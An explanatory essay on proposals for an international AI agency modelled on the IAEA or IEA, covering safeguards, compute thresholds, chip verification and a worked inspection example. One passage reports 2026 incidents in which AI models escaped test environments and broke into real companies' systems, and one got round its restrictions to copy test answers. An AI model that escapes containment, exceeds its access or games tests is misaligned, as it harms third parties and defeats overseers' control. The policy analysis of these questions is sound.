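# Proposals for an International Agency to Regulate AI, Modelled on the IAEA or the International Energy Agency, and Why They Are Considered Unlikely

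## The two energy agencies and what each does

An international agency for artificial intelligence (AI) would oversee the most powerful AI systems under an agreement between governments. In some proposals, it would have the right to send inspectors into the places where companies build and run these systems. Company heads, scientists and governments have proposed such an agency many times since 2023, usually citing an existing energy agency as a model. Nobody has created one, and many analysts doubt that anybody will. They question whether outsiders can inspect AI at all, whether the United States and China would let them, and what would happen to a state that broke the rules.

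The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Energy Agency (IEA) have nearly the same name, but the proposals almost always mean the IAEA, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In their literature review, *International AI Institutions* (2023), Maas and Villalobos found that a significant part of the literature refers to some sort of "IAEA for AI". Brad Smith and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, in the foreword to the company's *Global Governance* (2024), named six institutions that people had begun to invoke in debates about AI, including the IAEA but not the IEA.

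The IEA, founded in 1974, is a group of oil-importing states. Its members share data and emergency plans, but it does not carry out inspections. It studies AI only in relation to energy. Its programme for 2025 and 2026 covers the electricity that data centres use and how AI could help run power systems or speed up energy research.

### How the IAEA checks a state

The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957 and calls its system of checks "safeguards". Trevor Findlay, who wrote the chapter on the agency in the Microsoft volume, admits that the name confuses outsiders. The system runs in a yearly cycle. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*, the agency collects information about a state and compares it with the state's own declarations, designs checks for that state, carries them out, and draws a conclusion.

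IAEA safeguards start with a declaration in which a state tells the agency what nuclear materials it holds, how much of each, and where. Enriched uranium and plutonium matter most because both can be used in civil power programmes and in bombs.

Inspectors then check the declaration against the material itself. Their basic method is nuclear material accountancy, which Nuclear Engineering International compares to a stock-take in a warehouse. The amount at the last count, plus what has arrived, minus what has left, should match what the inspectors now measure. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has tampered with the material between visits. The agency also analyses samples, satellite images, published information and, in extreme cases, intelligence from member states. Much of the work is physical. Georgia Tech describes inspectors counting spent fuel rods in cooling ponds, checking seals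 on centrifuges and carrying heavy equipment down miles of corridor. In April 2021 such work allowed them to confirm that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for power programmes and about 90 per cent for weapons.

The IAEA has few inspectors for its task. Findlay puts the number at roughly 200, while an IAEA booklet gives around 275. According to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026), Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the previous year, at more than 1,400 sites. That is about 50 to 70 days per inspector.

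What the IAEA can conclude each year depends on how much access a state has granted. Checking the material a state has declared is easier than establishing that it has no undeclared material. After a secret Iraqi weapons programme was discovered in 1991, the agency negotiated a supplement to its agreements, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. States may refuse it, and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria are among those that have not brought it into force. The IAEA's statement for 2024 reported that 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all of a state's nuclear material, and that 137 of these also had the protocol. The agency gave its fullest assurance, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, for 75 of the 190 states where it works. For another 61 states with the protocol and 31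 without it, the agency could give that assurance only for declared material. It had not finished evaluating whether the 61 had any undeclared material.

Inspectors report what they find, and the Board of Governors, a political body of 35 states, decides whether it amounts to a breach. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that 13 of these states hold their seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, while the General Conference of all members elects the other 22 for two years, taking regional balance into account. If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, Article XII.C of the agency's Statute requires it to report the breach to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. The IAEA's role ends there because it has no power to punish. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but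 any binding decision needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France).

Iran has slowly passed through every one of these steps. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors visited three places that Iran had never declared, and the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at each. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Board then put off the report to the Security Council three times. It voted for the report on 9 September 2026 by 23 to three, with eight states abstaining. Russia, China and Niger voted against. By then inspectors had been out of most Iranian sites for over a year, because Israel and the United States had bombed several of them. Grossi told the Council that the agency, which could still watch from a distance, had seen no sign of rebuilding.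 But he added that "nothing replaces access to the facilities", as Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* (2026) reported, and he could not say what had become of 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

### Why states let the inspectors in

Findlay calls safeguards "the most radical impingement on national sovereignty yet devised". States let the agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses, and in return it helps them use nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming. In the early years, states agreed to safeguards in individual deals when they wanted nuclear material from abroad, so that the supplier could be sure how the material would be used.

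The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, extended the exchange to most of the world and made the inspections compulsory there. States without nuclear weapons promised not to make or acquire them and to place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, and the treaty recognised their right to civil nuclear technology. The five nuclear-weapon states made no such promises. The treaty defines them as the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China (Department of Energy, 2021). The IAEA checks selected facilities in these five states under voluntary agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular items.

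Nearly all states without nuclear weapons have comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted only four without one in force at the end of 2024. But the treaty's compulsory inspections apply only to states that renounced nuclear weapons, so the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have never had to accept them. A proposal for compulsory inspections of AI development in those two countries would therefore give an agency a power over them that the IAEA lacks.

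The IAEA's compulsory inspections serve only to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Its work to prevent nuclear accidents and nuclear terrorism, which enthusiasts for an "IAEA for AI" mention less often, relies on recommended standards, voluntary reports, review conferences and visiting missions that assess a state's arrangements and advise on them. Each state remains responsible for its own nuclear safety and security. Governments extended this system after the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima but added no compulsory inspections. Findlay credits the missions with real improvements over the years, but also finds that agreed standards tend to sink to the lowest common denominator.

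### What an AI agency would have to watch

The IAEA can build its system around a few rare materials. An agency for AI would need an equivalent, and most proposals suggest the largest models and the machines that train them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) advises an international body to concentrate on advanced systems that pose global risks, since billions of people already use AI every day and no agency could oversee all of it. The paper concedes that the line is hard to draw and keeps moving, because frontier models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached, become outdated and widely available within a year.

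Compute means the chips and processing work that developers use to train and run AI models. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. For example, a company planning a training run above the threshold might have to register it or ask for permission. People who design agencies are drawn to compute because, unlike an algorithm, it has a location. Ho and colleagues suggest that major projects may be easier to track because advanced AI depends on large computing resources, and they note that a few countries hold most of the cloud-computing industry and the chip supply chain.

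Verification means that outsiders check whether a party to an agreement does what it promised. Nuclear safeguards are one form of it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification process, and Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of the convention until defectors exposed the programme. Soft law consists of declarations, codes and standards that states accept without a legal duty to follow them. Much of what governments have so far agreed on AI is soft law, including the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the code of conduct for developers that the G7 countries adopted in 2023.

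### The jobs an international body could have

Ho and colleagues, eleven authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, list eight functions that international institutions might perform for AI and group them into four possible organisations. Maas and Villalobos collected 49 proposals for new institutions and sorted them into seven models. The two schemes use different categories, but much of what they contain can be ordered by how much it requires of states.

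| Job, from weakest to strongest | What the body does | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Brings experts together to establish what they know about AI's capabilities and risks, and prescribes nothing | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Standards | Writes rules for safe development and helps states to put them into national law | International Civil Aviation Organization |
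| Monitoring | Collects reports from states, or reviews whether their laws and regulators meet the standards | Financial Action Task Force |
| Inspection | Enters sites and checks for itself what happens there | IAEA |
| Enforcement | Penalises those who break the rules, or stops them | UN Security Council |

Even the least powerful role for an agency, assessing the science, is harder for AI than for climate. Ho and colleagues envisage a Commission on Frontier AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. At the time of their paper, the panel's latest assessment had been written by 234 scientists and drew on 14,000 research papers. There was much less research on the risks of advanced AI, and experts disagreed about the basic dangers.

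In the least intrusive form of monitoring, states report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, goes further and examines whether each country has adopted the right laws. Bodies of this type sometimes also check whether a country applies them. Detecting and inspecting large data centres would be more intrusive still, and Ho and colleagues describe it as "partly analogous to IAEA safeguards". They judge that consensus becomes harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

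A few proposals extend to enforcement. Among those that Maas and Villalobos reviewed, Nindler's would create an agency for safe AI research whose rules the Security Council could back with force in extreme cases. Turchin and colleagues imagined a control agency under the United Nations and acknowledged that it would amount to a world government for containing AI.

The IAEA does several of these jobs. It writes standards, monitors and inspects, but leaves enforcement to the Security Council. Maas and Villalobos list it under two of their models, the coordination of policy and the enforcement of restrictions, and list its reserve bank of nuclear fuel under a third, the distribution of benefits. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" can therefore mean different things. Some want inspectors. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, invoked the agency both for safety rules and as a way to share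 AI's benefits with poorer countries. Several overlapping institutions can also divide the jobs with no body above them, an arrangement that scholars call a regime complex, and a club of states can keep the benefits of cooperation for governments that meet its conditions.

The table does not include joint research, emergency response or technology sharing, because they are not ways of holding a state to a rule. But sharing technology does affect how much inspection states will accept, as help with civil nuclear power did. Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would acquire or develop advanced AI and could offer access to countries that agree to regulate it strictly. They also warn that if the most powerful systems are general-purpose and spread easily, the reward for joining may be the same technology the rules are meant to contain.

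## The case for an inspecting agency modelled on the IAEA

OpenAI, whose own work such an agency would inspect, made one of the first prominent calls for an "IAEA for AI". In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then three of the company's leaders, wrote that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning future systems far more capable than human experts. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. The authority could also restrict how widely a company deployed a system and set the level of security around it.

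The three authors wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Individual countries would settle other matters, such as what an AI may say, and developers could go on building models below the threshold without licences or audits. The authors compared the risks of the systems of 2023 to those of other internet technologies, which implies that no product then on the market needed inspection. They suggested that companies begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require, and that individual countries follow. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make the scheme workable.

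They also suggest that the leading developers might agree, with the new organisation's backing, to limit how much the capability of frontier models grows each year. This goes further than anything the IAEA does, since the agency does not limit how many power stations a state builds.

In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he favoured the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He added that only member states, not the UN Secretariat, could create one.

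The argument for backing a treaty with inspections is that competing states may not trust each other to comply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaties that researchers and campaigners had proposed since 2023. It found three common reasons for preferring international agreements to national laws: the supply chain for AI hardware crosses borders, the harm could cross them too, and competition could lead states to neglect safety. Inspection mainly addresses the third. A government that makes its companies stop for safety tests may fall behind a rival that does not, and it will accept that risk more readily if it can see that the rival's companies stop as well. A promise alone is little assurance, as the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme showed.

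Supporters also point out that there are few places to inspect. In July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power of the world's leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 per cent, according to The Next Web (2026). Inspectors would therefore need access to only two countries to reach most of this computing power, but either government could defeat the scheme by refusing them access.

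### A detailed design

Early calls for an agency were mostly short. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024), a researcher at the University of Cambridge, complained that the people who raised the idea in mid-2023, including academics, company heads, Guterres and the Pope, had offered no substantive plan. His own plan is for an International AI Agency, with national regulation beneath it and a treaty on chip exports to support it. He also proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier models together, but the agency could exist without that project.

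Belfield's plan starts with national rules. A company would have to tell its government before it began a training run above a compute threshold. He puts the threshold at about 10²⁶ FLOP, which by his figures is five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Over time, companies could be required to ask for permission instead of just giving notice. The company would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as the builders of nuclear power stations do. It would also have to protect the model against theft, let auditors see usage reports from its largest data centres, and allow outsiders to test the model before release. When Belfield wrote, an executive order by President Biden already required American companies to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Belfield meant to build on that rule, but President Trump revoked the order in January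 2025.

The agency would bring these national rules into line with one another and check that states applied them. Belfield gives it the two purposes that the IAEA has, to spread the benefits of a technology and to keep its use safe. He expects it to grow in stages:

1. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, evaluate the frontier models of 2025.
2. The institutes share data and methods through their international network.
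3. Governments use the series of international AI summits to turn common practice into standards.
4. The agency begins to monitor compliance. At first it compares what companies publish with what they promised, and later it checks chips remotely.
5. Inspectors visit data centres.

Belfield calls the last stage a long-term goal. The IAEA opened in 1957 but did not agree its model for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s. Belfield would confine AI inspectors to the largest data centres and limit what they could look at, because companies will fear for their trade secrets. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for that reason. Inspectors might choose chips or racks at random and check that nobody had tampered with the equipment monitoring that hardware.

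Belfield would like every leading AI state to join the agency, since members that follow the rules do not want to lose out to states that ignore them. But he doubts that China will join, citing the general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese objections to American export controls on chips, and Western fears of espionage. He thinks an agency of the United States and its allies is more likely.

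The treaty on chips, which Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, would support this agency as the NPT supports the IAEA. Article III of the NPT restricts the export of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would likewise refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's rules, and would resume sales once it complied.

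Belfield thinks this would work for two reasons. First, chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a state cannot stockpile them and then leave. Second, very few companies can make them. He notes that each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an advanced chip have only one to three. All of those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

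Members would first give each chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then make random checks along the supply chain. Later chips could have features that confirm their location or stop them from working without continuing permission. Belfield also describes chips that would not start a large training run until several parties had approved it, which would give each party a veto, a power the IAEA does not have over reactors.

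The treaty would put the most pressure on countries that import all their advanced chips, and much less on the United States, whose companies design them. Belfield thinks Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, might resent it. China was already under American export controls when he wrote, and he argues that the agreement would at least offer a way to have them loosened, though only if China let outsiders verify its assurances. His design therefore gives countries that do not lead in AI the strongest reason to cooperate.

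Belfield also replies to three common criticisms. Some critics say that governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on that of nuclear weapons in 1957. He answers that tests of each new generation of models will supply evidence. Others object that software is intangible, and he replies that training a frontier model takes an enormous physical facility. He also rejects the charge that the IAEA has failed, citing its success in building agreement on safeguards and in detecting breaches. Iran's case supports him on detection but also shows that an agency can lose access when it most needs it.

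He acknowledges that the plan assumes better models will go on needing more compute in large, visible data centres. He writes that if developers found much more efficient methods, or could spread one training run over many sites, the case for all of these institutions would be much weaker.

### Where to begin and where to draw the line

In RegulatingAI Podcast's *Why the World Needs an International AI Agency* (2025), Mark Robinson of the University of Oxford proposed starting with a bilateral agreement between the United States and China, the rivals that Belfield expects to stay apart. The agreement, possibly made by 2028, would cover the use of AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Once it had built some trust, it could grow into an International AI Agency backed by the UN. The agency might open with about 70 staff, a director general and a board of governors, and gain credibility over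 time.

Robinson cites ITER, an experimental fusion reactor on which the United States, China and Russia share intellectual property, as evidence that rivals can work together. But he says its 21-page agreement took 20 years to negotiate, which does not suggest that an agency would follow quickly. He also accepts that algorithms are harder to verify than uranium. His first step avoids that difficulty by having two governments promise to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions. They could do this without opening a data centre to anyone, so it would give them no practice in inspection.

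Other authors start from the text of a treaty, so they must specify which models it covers. Scholefield and colleagues found that most of them set a training compute threshold, usually lower than those in national laws. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Biden's executive order used 10²⁶. The review gives thresholds from the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, a treaty drafted by Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI. The comparison with GPT-4 uses Belfield's estimate that its training took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

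| Proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Share of GPT-4's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 1/20,000 |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 1/200 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 1/20 |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | 1/2 |

A lower threshold requires a larger agency. Belfield's plan is practical partly because it concerns only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. The lowest threshold in the table would cover GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. Monitoring every project of that size would be a far larger task. Thresholds also need regular revision, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review theirs.

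Some of these treaties would restrict training as well as require inspections. Under Bilge's treaty, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10²⁵, only slightly more than GPT-4 took. Miotti and Wasil would also reserve models above 10²⁴ FLOP for an international consortium.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a milder arrangement, in which an international network of AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold, along with their developers' security and internal governance. The network could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. This would give auditors real authority without a large new central agency. But they concede that the tests are immature. Small changes in how a tester words a question can alter the result, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might do harm. Britain's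 AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A nuclear inspector can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but an AI inspector who confirmed that a company had declared a training run would be much less sure how dangerous the resulting model was.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, revived the comparison with the IAEA in PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*. He argued that the UN works only on the demand side of AI, meaning its uses and social effects, and has no presence where companies build, test and release frontier models. He wrote that no international body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and that countries have no shared system for reporting incidents.

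As a result, a few governments decide for everyone. Accascina described how the White House used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's most capable model, then two weeks later allowed about a hundred American institutions to use it. Britain and the United States test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers, and he asked why the other 191 UN member states should not have the same assurance. He thought the companies might welcome an international evaluation because it would carry weight in more markets and could spare them separate deals with each country.

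As a first step, Accascina proposes that the UN form a small evaluation unit from assets it already has, such as its International Computing Centre, and invite the companies to extend their voluntary agreements to it. The unit would examine models only with the developers' consent, and would probably need the US government's consent too. In October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block that had stopped American laboratories from giving Britain's institute early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Having blocked access for a close ally, Washington could do the same to a UN unit.

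He is encouraged that the United States and the Soviet Union overcame their rivalry between 1953 and 1957 to found the IAEA. He writes that both concluded that "mutual visibility was preferable to mutual opacity". The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because neither power ever had to accept the IAEA's compulsory inspections.

By the autumn, a series of accidents had made the subject more urgent. AI models had escaped from the closed environments where companies were testing their hacking skills and broken into other organisations' systems. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) lists several cases. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real companies after a testing partner's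 environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. Two of those companies learned of the breach from Anthropic. Meta confirmed a similar case in August, and a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI got round its restrictions and copied test answers from a public website.

On 21 September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal that referred to such incidents. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders asked companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states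 when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds.

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. The appeal does not mention the IAEA or inspection. Its phrase "enable verification" could mean inspectors, remote checks on chips or a review of documents, and this vagueness probably made it easier to sign. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The appeal binds nobody and sets no thresholds. Guterres welcomed it the same day in a post that Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models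 by Finland* (2026) quoted, and again left the next step to member states.

Scientists had meanwhile narrowed their requests. In an earlier statement, Chinese and Western researchers recommended that governments register models above a capability threshold and monitor large data centres (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*). Another group of scientists appealed for national authorities to respond to AI incidents and cooperate with one another, and for a new international body in the long term (Fortune, 2024).

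*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), published by about 400 scientists on 13 October, deals with containment, or keeping a model inside its test environment. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want companies to disconnect models with hacking skills from the internet by default. They also want an international body to set standards for models that need a connection and to keep a record of containment failures. Companies would have to report failures to this body, which would eventually publish them. The signatories do not ask for inspectors. By 19 October the letter had 499 signatures, InfoCom reported. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, CNA reported.

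The scientists' request is sensible for the accidents that prompted it. Nobody was hiding a training run, so an agency that counted chips would have missed every case. Inspectors who examined the test environments might have noticed an open internet connection, but a compulsory standard and a duty to report would probably have worked as well, with less political difficulty. Inspection is a remedy for deliberate concealment, and none of these companies is known to have concealed a model from its government.

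Only two of these proposals, OpenAI's and Belfield's, explicitly provide for inspections by an international body. Scholefield and colleagues would give a network of institutes the power to audit. Accascina wants evaluators inside the laboratories by invitation, Robinson leaves the agency's powers to a later stage, and the Norwegian and Finnish leaders ask for verification without saying what kind. The scientists of October 2026 ask only for standards and incident reports. The proposals with the most signatures would also require the least of states, which suggests that support for "an IAEA for AI" is broader than support for inspectors.

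### One training run, from declaration to finding

No agency has yet inspected a training run, but Belfield's design and the IAEA's practice show how an inspection might proceed. Suppose a company in a member state plans to train a model for 90 days on 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run would use about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above Belfield's threshold.

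The agency would use a registry to track roughly where AI chips are. Manufacturers would report sales, and data centre operators would report arrivals. If 50,000 chips left the factory and only 40,000 arrived, the last recorded owner would have to explain the difference.

The company declares to its government when and where the training run will take place and how much compute it will use. It adds a safety case that covers the capabilities it expects, the tests it plans and its protection against theft. The national regulator reviews the case and allows the run. It then passes the declaration to the agency, much as a state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA.

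The agency monitors the run remotely by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. The speed of a chip's reply indicates whether it is busy, without revealing what it is computing. A delay can also show that somebody has moved the chip to another country, because the signal has further to travel.

Inspectors would visit the data centre, choose racks at random, compare the chips with the registry and look for signs of tampering. They would not need to check every rack. If somebody had tampered with one rack in 20, inspectors who checked 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with. Testers would examine the model itself during training and before release.

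**Comparison.** The agency now compares the declaration with the evidence, as IAEA inspectors do when they count nuclear material. Suppose the monitoring shows that the chips were busy for 120 days, when the company declared 90. In the extra 30 days they could have performed about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the number used to train GPT-4. The company may have used the chips innocently, to answer customers' questions or run small experiments, but the agency cannot tell from the monitoring whether it did this or carried out a second, secret training run. The agency therefore asks for records of the work, and inspectors may return to check them.

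**Finding.** If the records account for the extra days, the agency concludes that the declaration was correct. If they do not, the inspectors can report only that they cannot explain part of the computing, which does not prove that the company trained an undeclared model. As at the IAEA, a board of member states would then decide whether the country had broken its agreement. If the board found a breach, members of the Secure Chips Agreement would stop selling advanced chips to that country until it complied.

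## A club of states modelled on the International Energy Agency

The IEA demands much less of states than the IAEA does. Industrial countries created it after an oil embargo, to protect themselves from further shortages. A similar body for AI would be a club of governments that helped one another when chips or computing power ran short.

### The rules for oil

Only members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, can join the International Energy Agency. According to Vajiram & Ravi's *International Energy Agency* (2024), a candidate must also hold 90 days' worth of oil, have a programme that could cut national consumption by up to 10 per cent, and have laws that let it take part in a joint response and that require oil companies to report information on request.

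China, the world's largest oil importer, cannot be a full member of the IEA because it is not in the OECD. The IEA's *Energy and AI* lists 32 members and places China among 13 "association countries", which work with the agency but have no vote and no duty to hold oil stocks.

The duty to hold oil stocks is the core of the system. The founding agreement at first required each member to hold enough to last at least 60 days without net oil imports, and the IEA raised this to 90 days in November 1976. The requirement is based on average daily net imports in the previous calendar year, so a country that averaged one million barrels a day needs 90 million barrels, and a net exporter needs none. The agreement also lets members count stand-by oil production and their capacity to switch to other fuels.

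The agreement also requires members to cut consumption and share the available oil if the group loses at least 7 per cent of its normal supply. The agency's staff decide whether a shortage has reached that level, and the measures then take effect unless the members vote to stop them. At the IAEA, by contrast, the Board decides whether a state is in non-compliance. In practice, IEA members have usually used a more flexible procedure, agreeing to release stocks together, as they did in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

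Each IEA member has the same number of basic votes, plus extra votes based on its oil consumption. An ordinary majority requires 60 per cent of the combined votes and half of the basic votes, so a few large consumers cannot outvote everyone else. Members must agree unanimously to any new obligation.

Member governments meet their obligations through their own laws. New Zealand's *International Energy Agreement Act 1976*, for example, gave the energy minister powers to do so. Companies report to their governments, which pass the data to the agency. Every few years, officials from other member countries review each member's emergency plans and energy policy and publish recommendations.

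The IEA does not regulate companies and cannot inspect a rival outside the club. It has little power even over its members. Australia's oil stocks fell below the required 90 days of net imports in 2012, but it remained a member.

### Who has proposed it

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for an "IEA for AI". *International AI Institutions*, the review of 49 proposals, does not mention the IEA in describing any of its seven models.

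The closest published proposal, the German Marshall Fund's *A Technology Task Force* from early 2023, called for a group of allied countries to protect supplies of semiconductors and green technology. It cited the IEA as a precedent because oil-importing countries had created that agency in response to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Members of the task force would share data on supply and demand, respond together to shortages, coordinate subsidies and try to settle their differences over export controls. But the proposal is brief and has no equivalent of the IEA's duty to hold stocks, its trigger for joint action or its voting rules.

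Other authors have compared chips with oil. Kumar (2022), in *Countries will solve the chip crisis by working together*, proposed an alliance of the United States and other democracies that would jointly fund factories and research and share intelligence to prevent unwanted technology transfers, but he does not mention the IEA. Nadaner and Gray, in *Taking Stock of Semiconductors*, called for an American chip reserve like the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which would be a national stock and would not involve a club of states.

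Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil*, come closest to applying the comparison to AI. They argue that oil is a more useful analogy than nuclear technology for American strategy on AI and chips. They recommend international bodies to oversee access to the raw materials for chips, but only policies and ethical norms for the use of AI itself.

An IEA for AI is therefore hypothetical, and its rules can only be inferred from the rules for oil.

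### What members could hold in reserve

Advanced chips would make a poor reserve because they soon go out of date, as Belfield noted. Oil stays useful for years in storage.

A reserve would also be expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put the year's spending on compute clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion. If half of that went on chips, a 90-day reserve for those companies alone would cost more than $80 billion, and its owners would have to keep replacing the chips. Chips are also scarce, so each one held in reserve would be one fewer for companies to use. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, makes a similar argument about exports, saying that every chip sold to a competing country is one fewer for American companies and their allies.

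A better option, modelled on the rule that lets IEA members count stand-by production, would be for governments to promise one another computing time. A country with 500,000 advanced chips in its data centres might promise 10 per cent of them, the same share as in the IEA's programme for cutting consumption. In an emergency it could then let a partner use 50,000 chips without having stored any. Private companies own most of these data centres, so governments would need legal powers to interrupt other work. The European Union has taken a step towards such powers for chip production. According to interface, a Berlin think tank, the EU's Chips Act introduced priority-rated orders, which require manufacturers to serve certain customers first in a crisis.

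This kind of help would not limit AI. Fifty thousand chips are enough for the 90-day training run in the earlier example, which was above Belfield's threshold for a declaration. A club could therefore help a member train a frontier model that an inspecting agency would want to examine.

Minerals fit the oil model best, since many can be stored for a long time and a powerful supplier is outside the group. ORF America's *How the UAE's Exit from OPEC Exposes the New Realities* cites an IEA finding that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average market share of 70 per cent. Between 2023 and 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths and of two metals used by chipmakers, gallium and germanium. The IEA already works on minerals. Its analysts Scanziani, Dhir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing an effective strategic stockpiling system for critical minerals*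 that minerals differ widely in their physical form, storage needs and supply chains, so a single rule like the 90-day requirement for oil would be hard to apply.

CETEx's *Critical Stocks Critical Stakes* (2025) considers the IEA as a possible host for coordinating national mineral stockpiles. But it warns that countries may struggle to agree on a joint stockpile when their main aims are industrial competitiveness or national security, because they would benefit unequally from it. Both aims are prominent in AI policy.

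### What would count as a shortage

The supply of AI chips could fail suddenly because it depends on so few companies. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Compute Hierarchy* notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. A war or a large earthquake in Taiwan would be a clear case for joint action. During the Covid pandemic, a shortage of ordinary chips forced manufacturers to cut their output of vehicles and electronic equipment, with losses of up to $500 billion, according to the Center for Global Development's *Shock-Proofing the Semiconductor Supply Chain*.

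Setting a trigger would be harder than it is for oil. The IEA can use the previous year's average because oil consumption usually changes little from one year to the next. If a country's use of computing power had doubled in a year, a reserve meant to last 90 days would last only 45. The club would have to revise its baseline often, perhaps every quarter. When a company could not buy all the chips it wanted, members would argue over whether the cause was a shortage or just high demand.

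An AI accident would not trigger action by such a club, because it would not cause a shortage. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, no member would have run short of anything. If a government then ordered its companies to stop training, the lost computing power would, if anything, count under the club's rules as a problem to fix.

### What members would report

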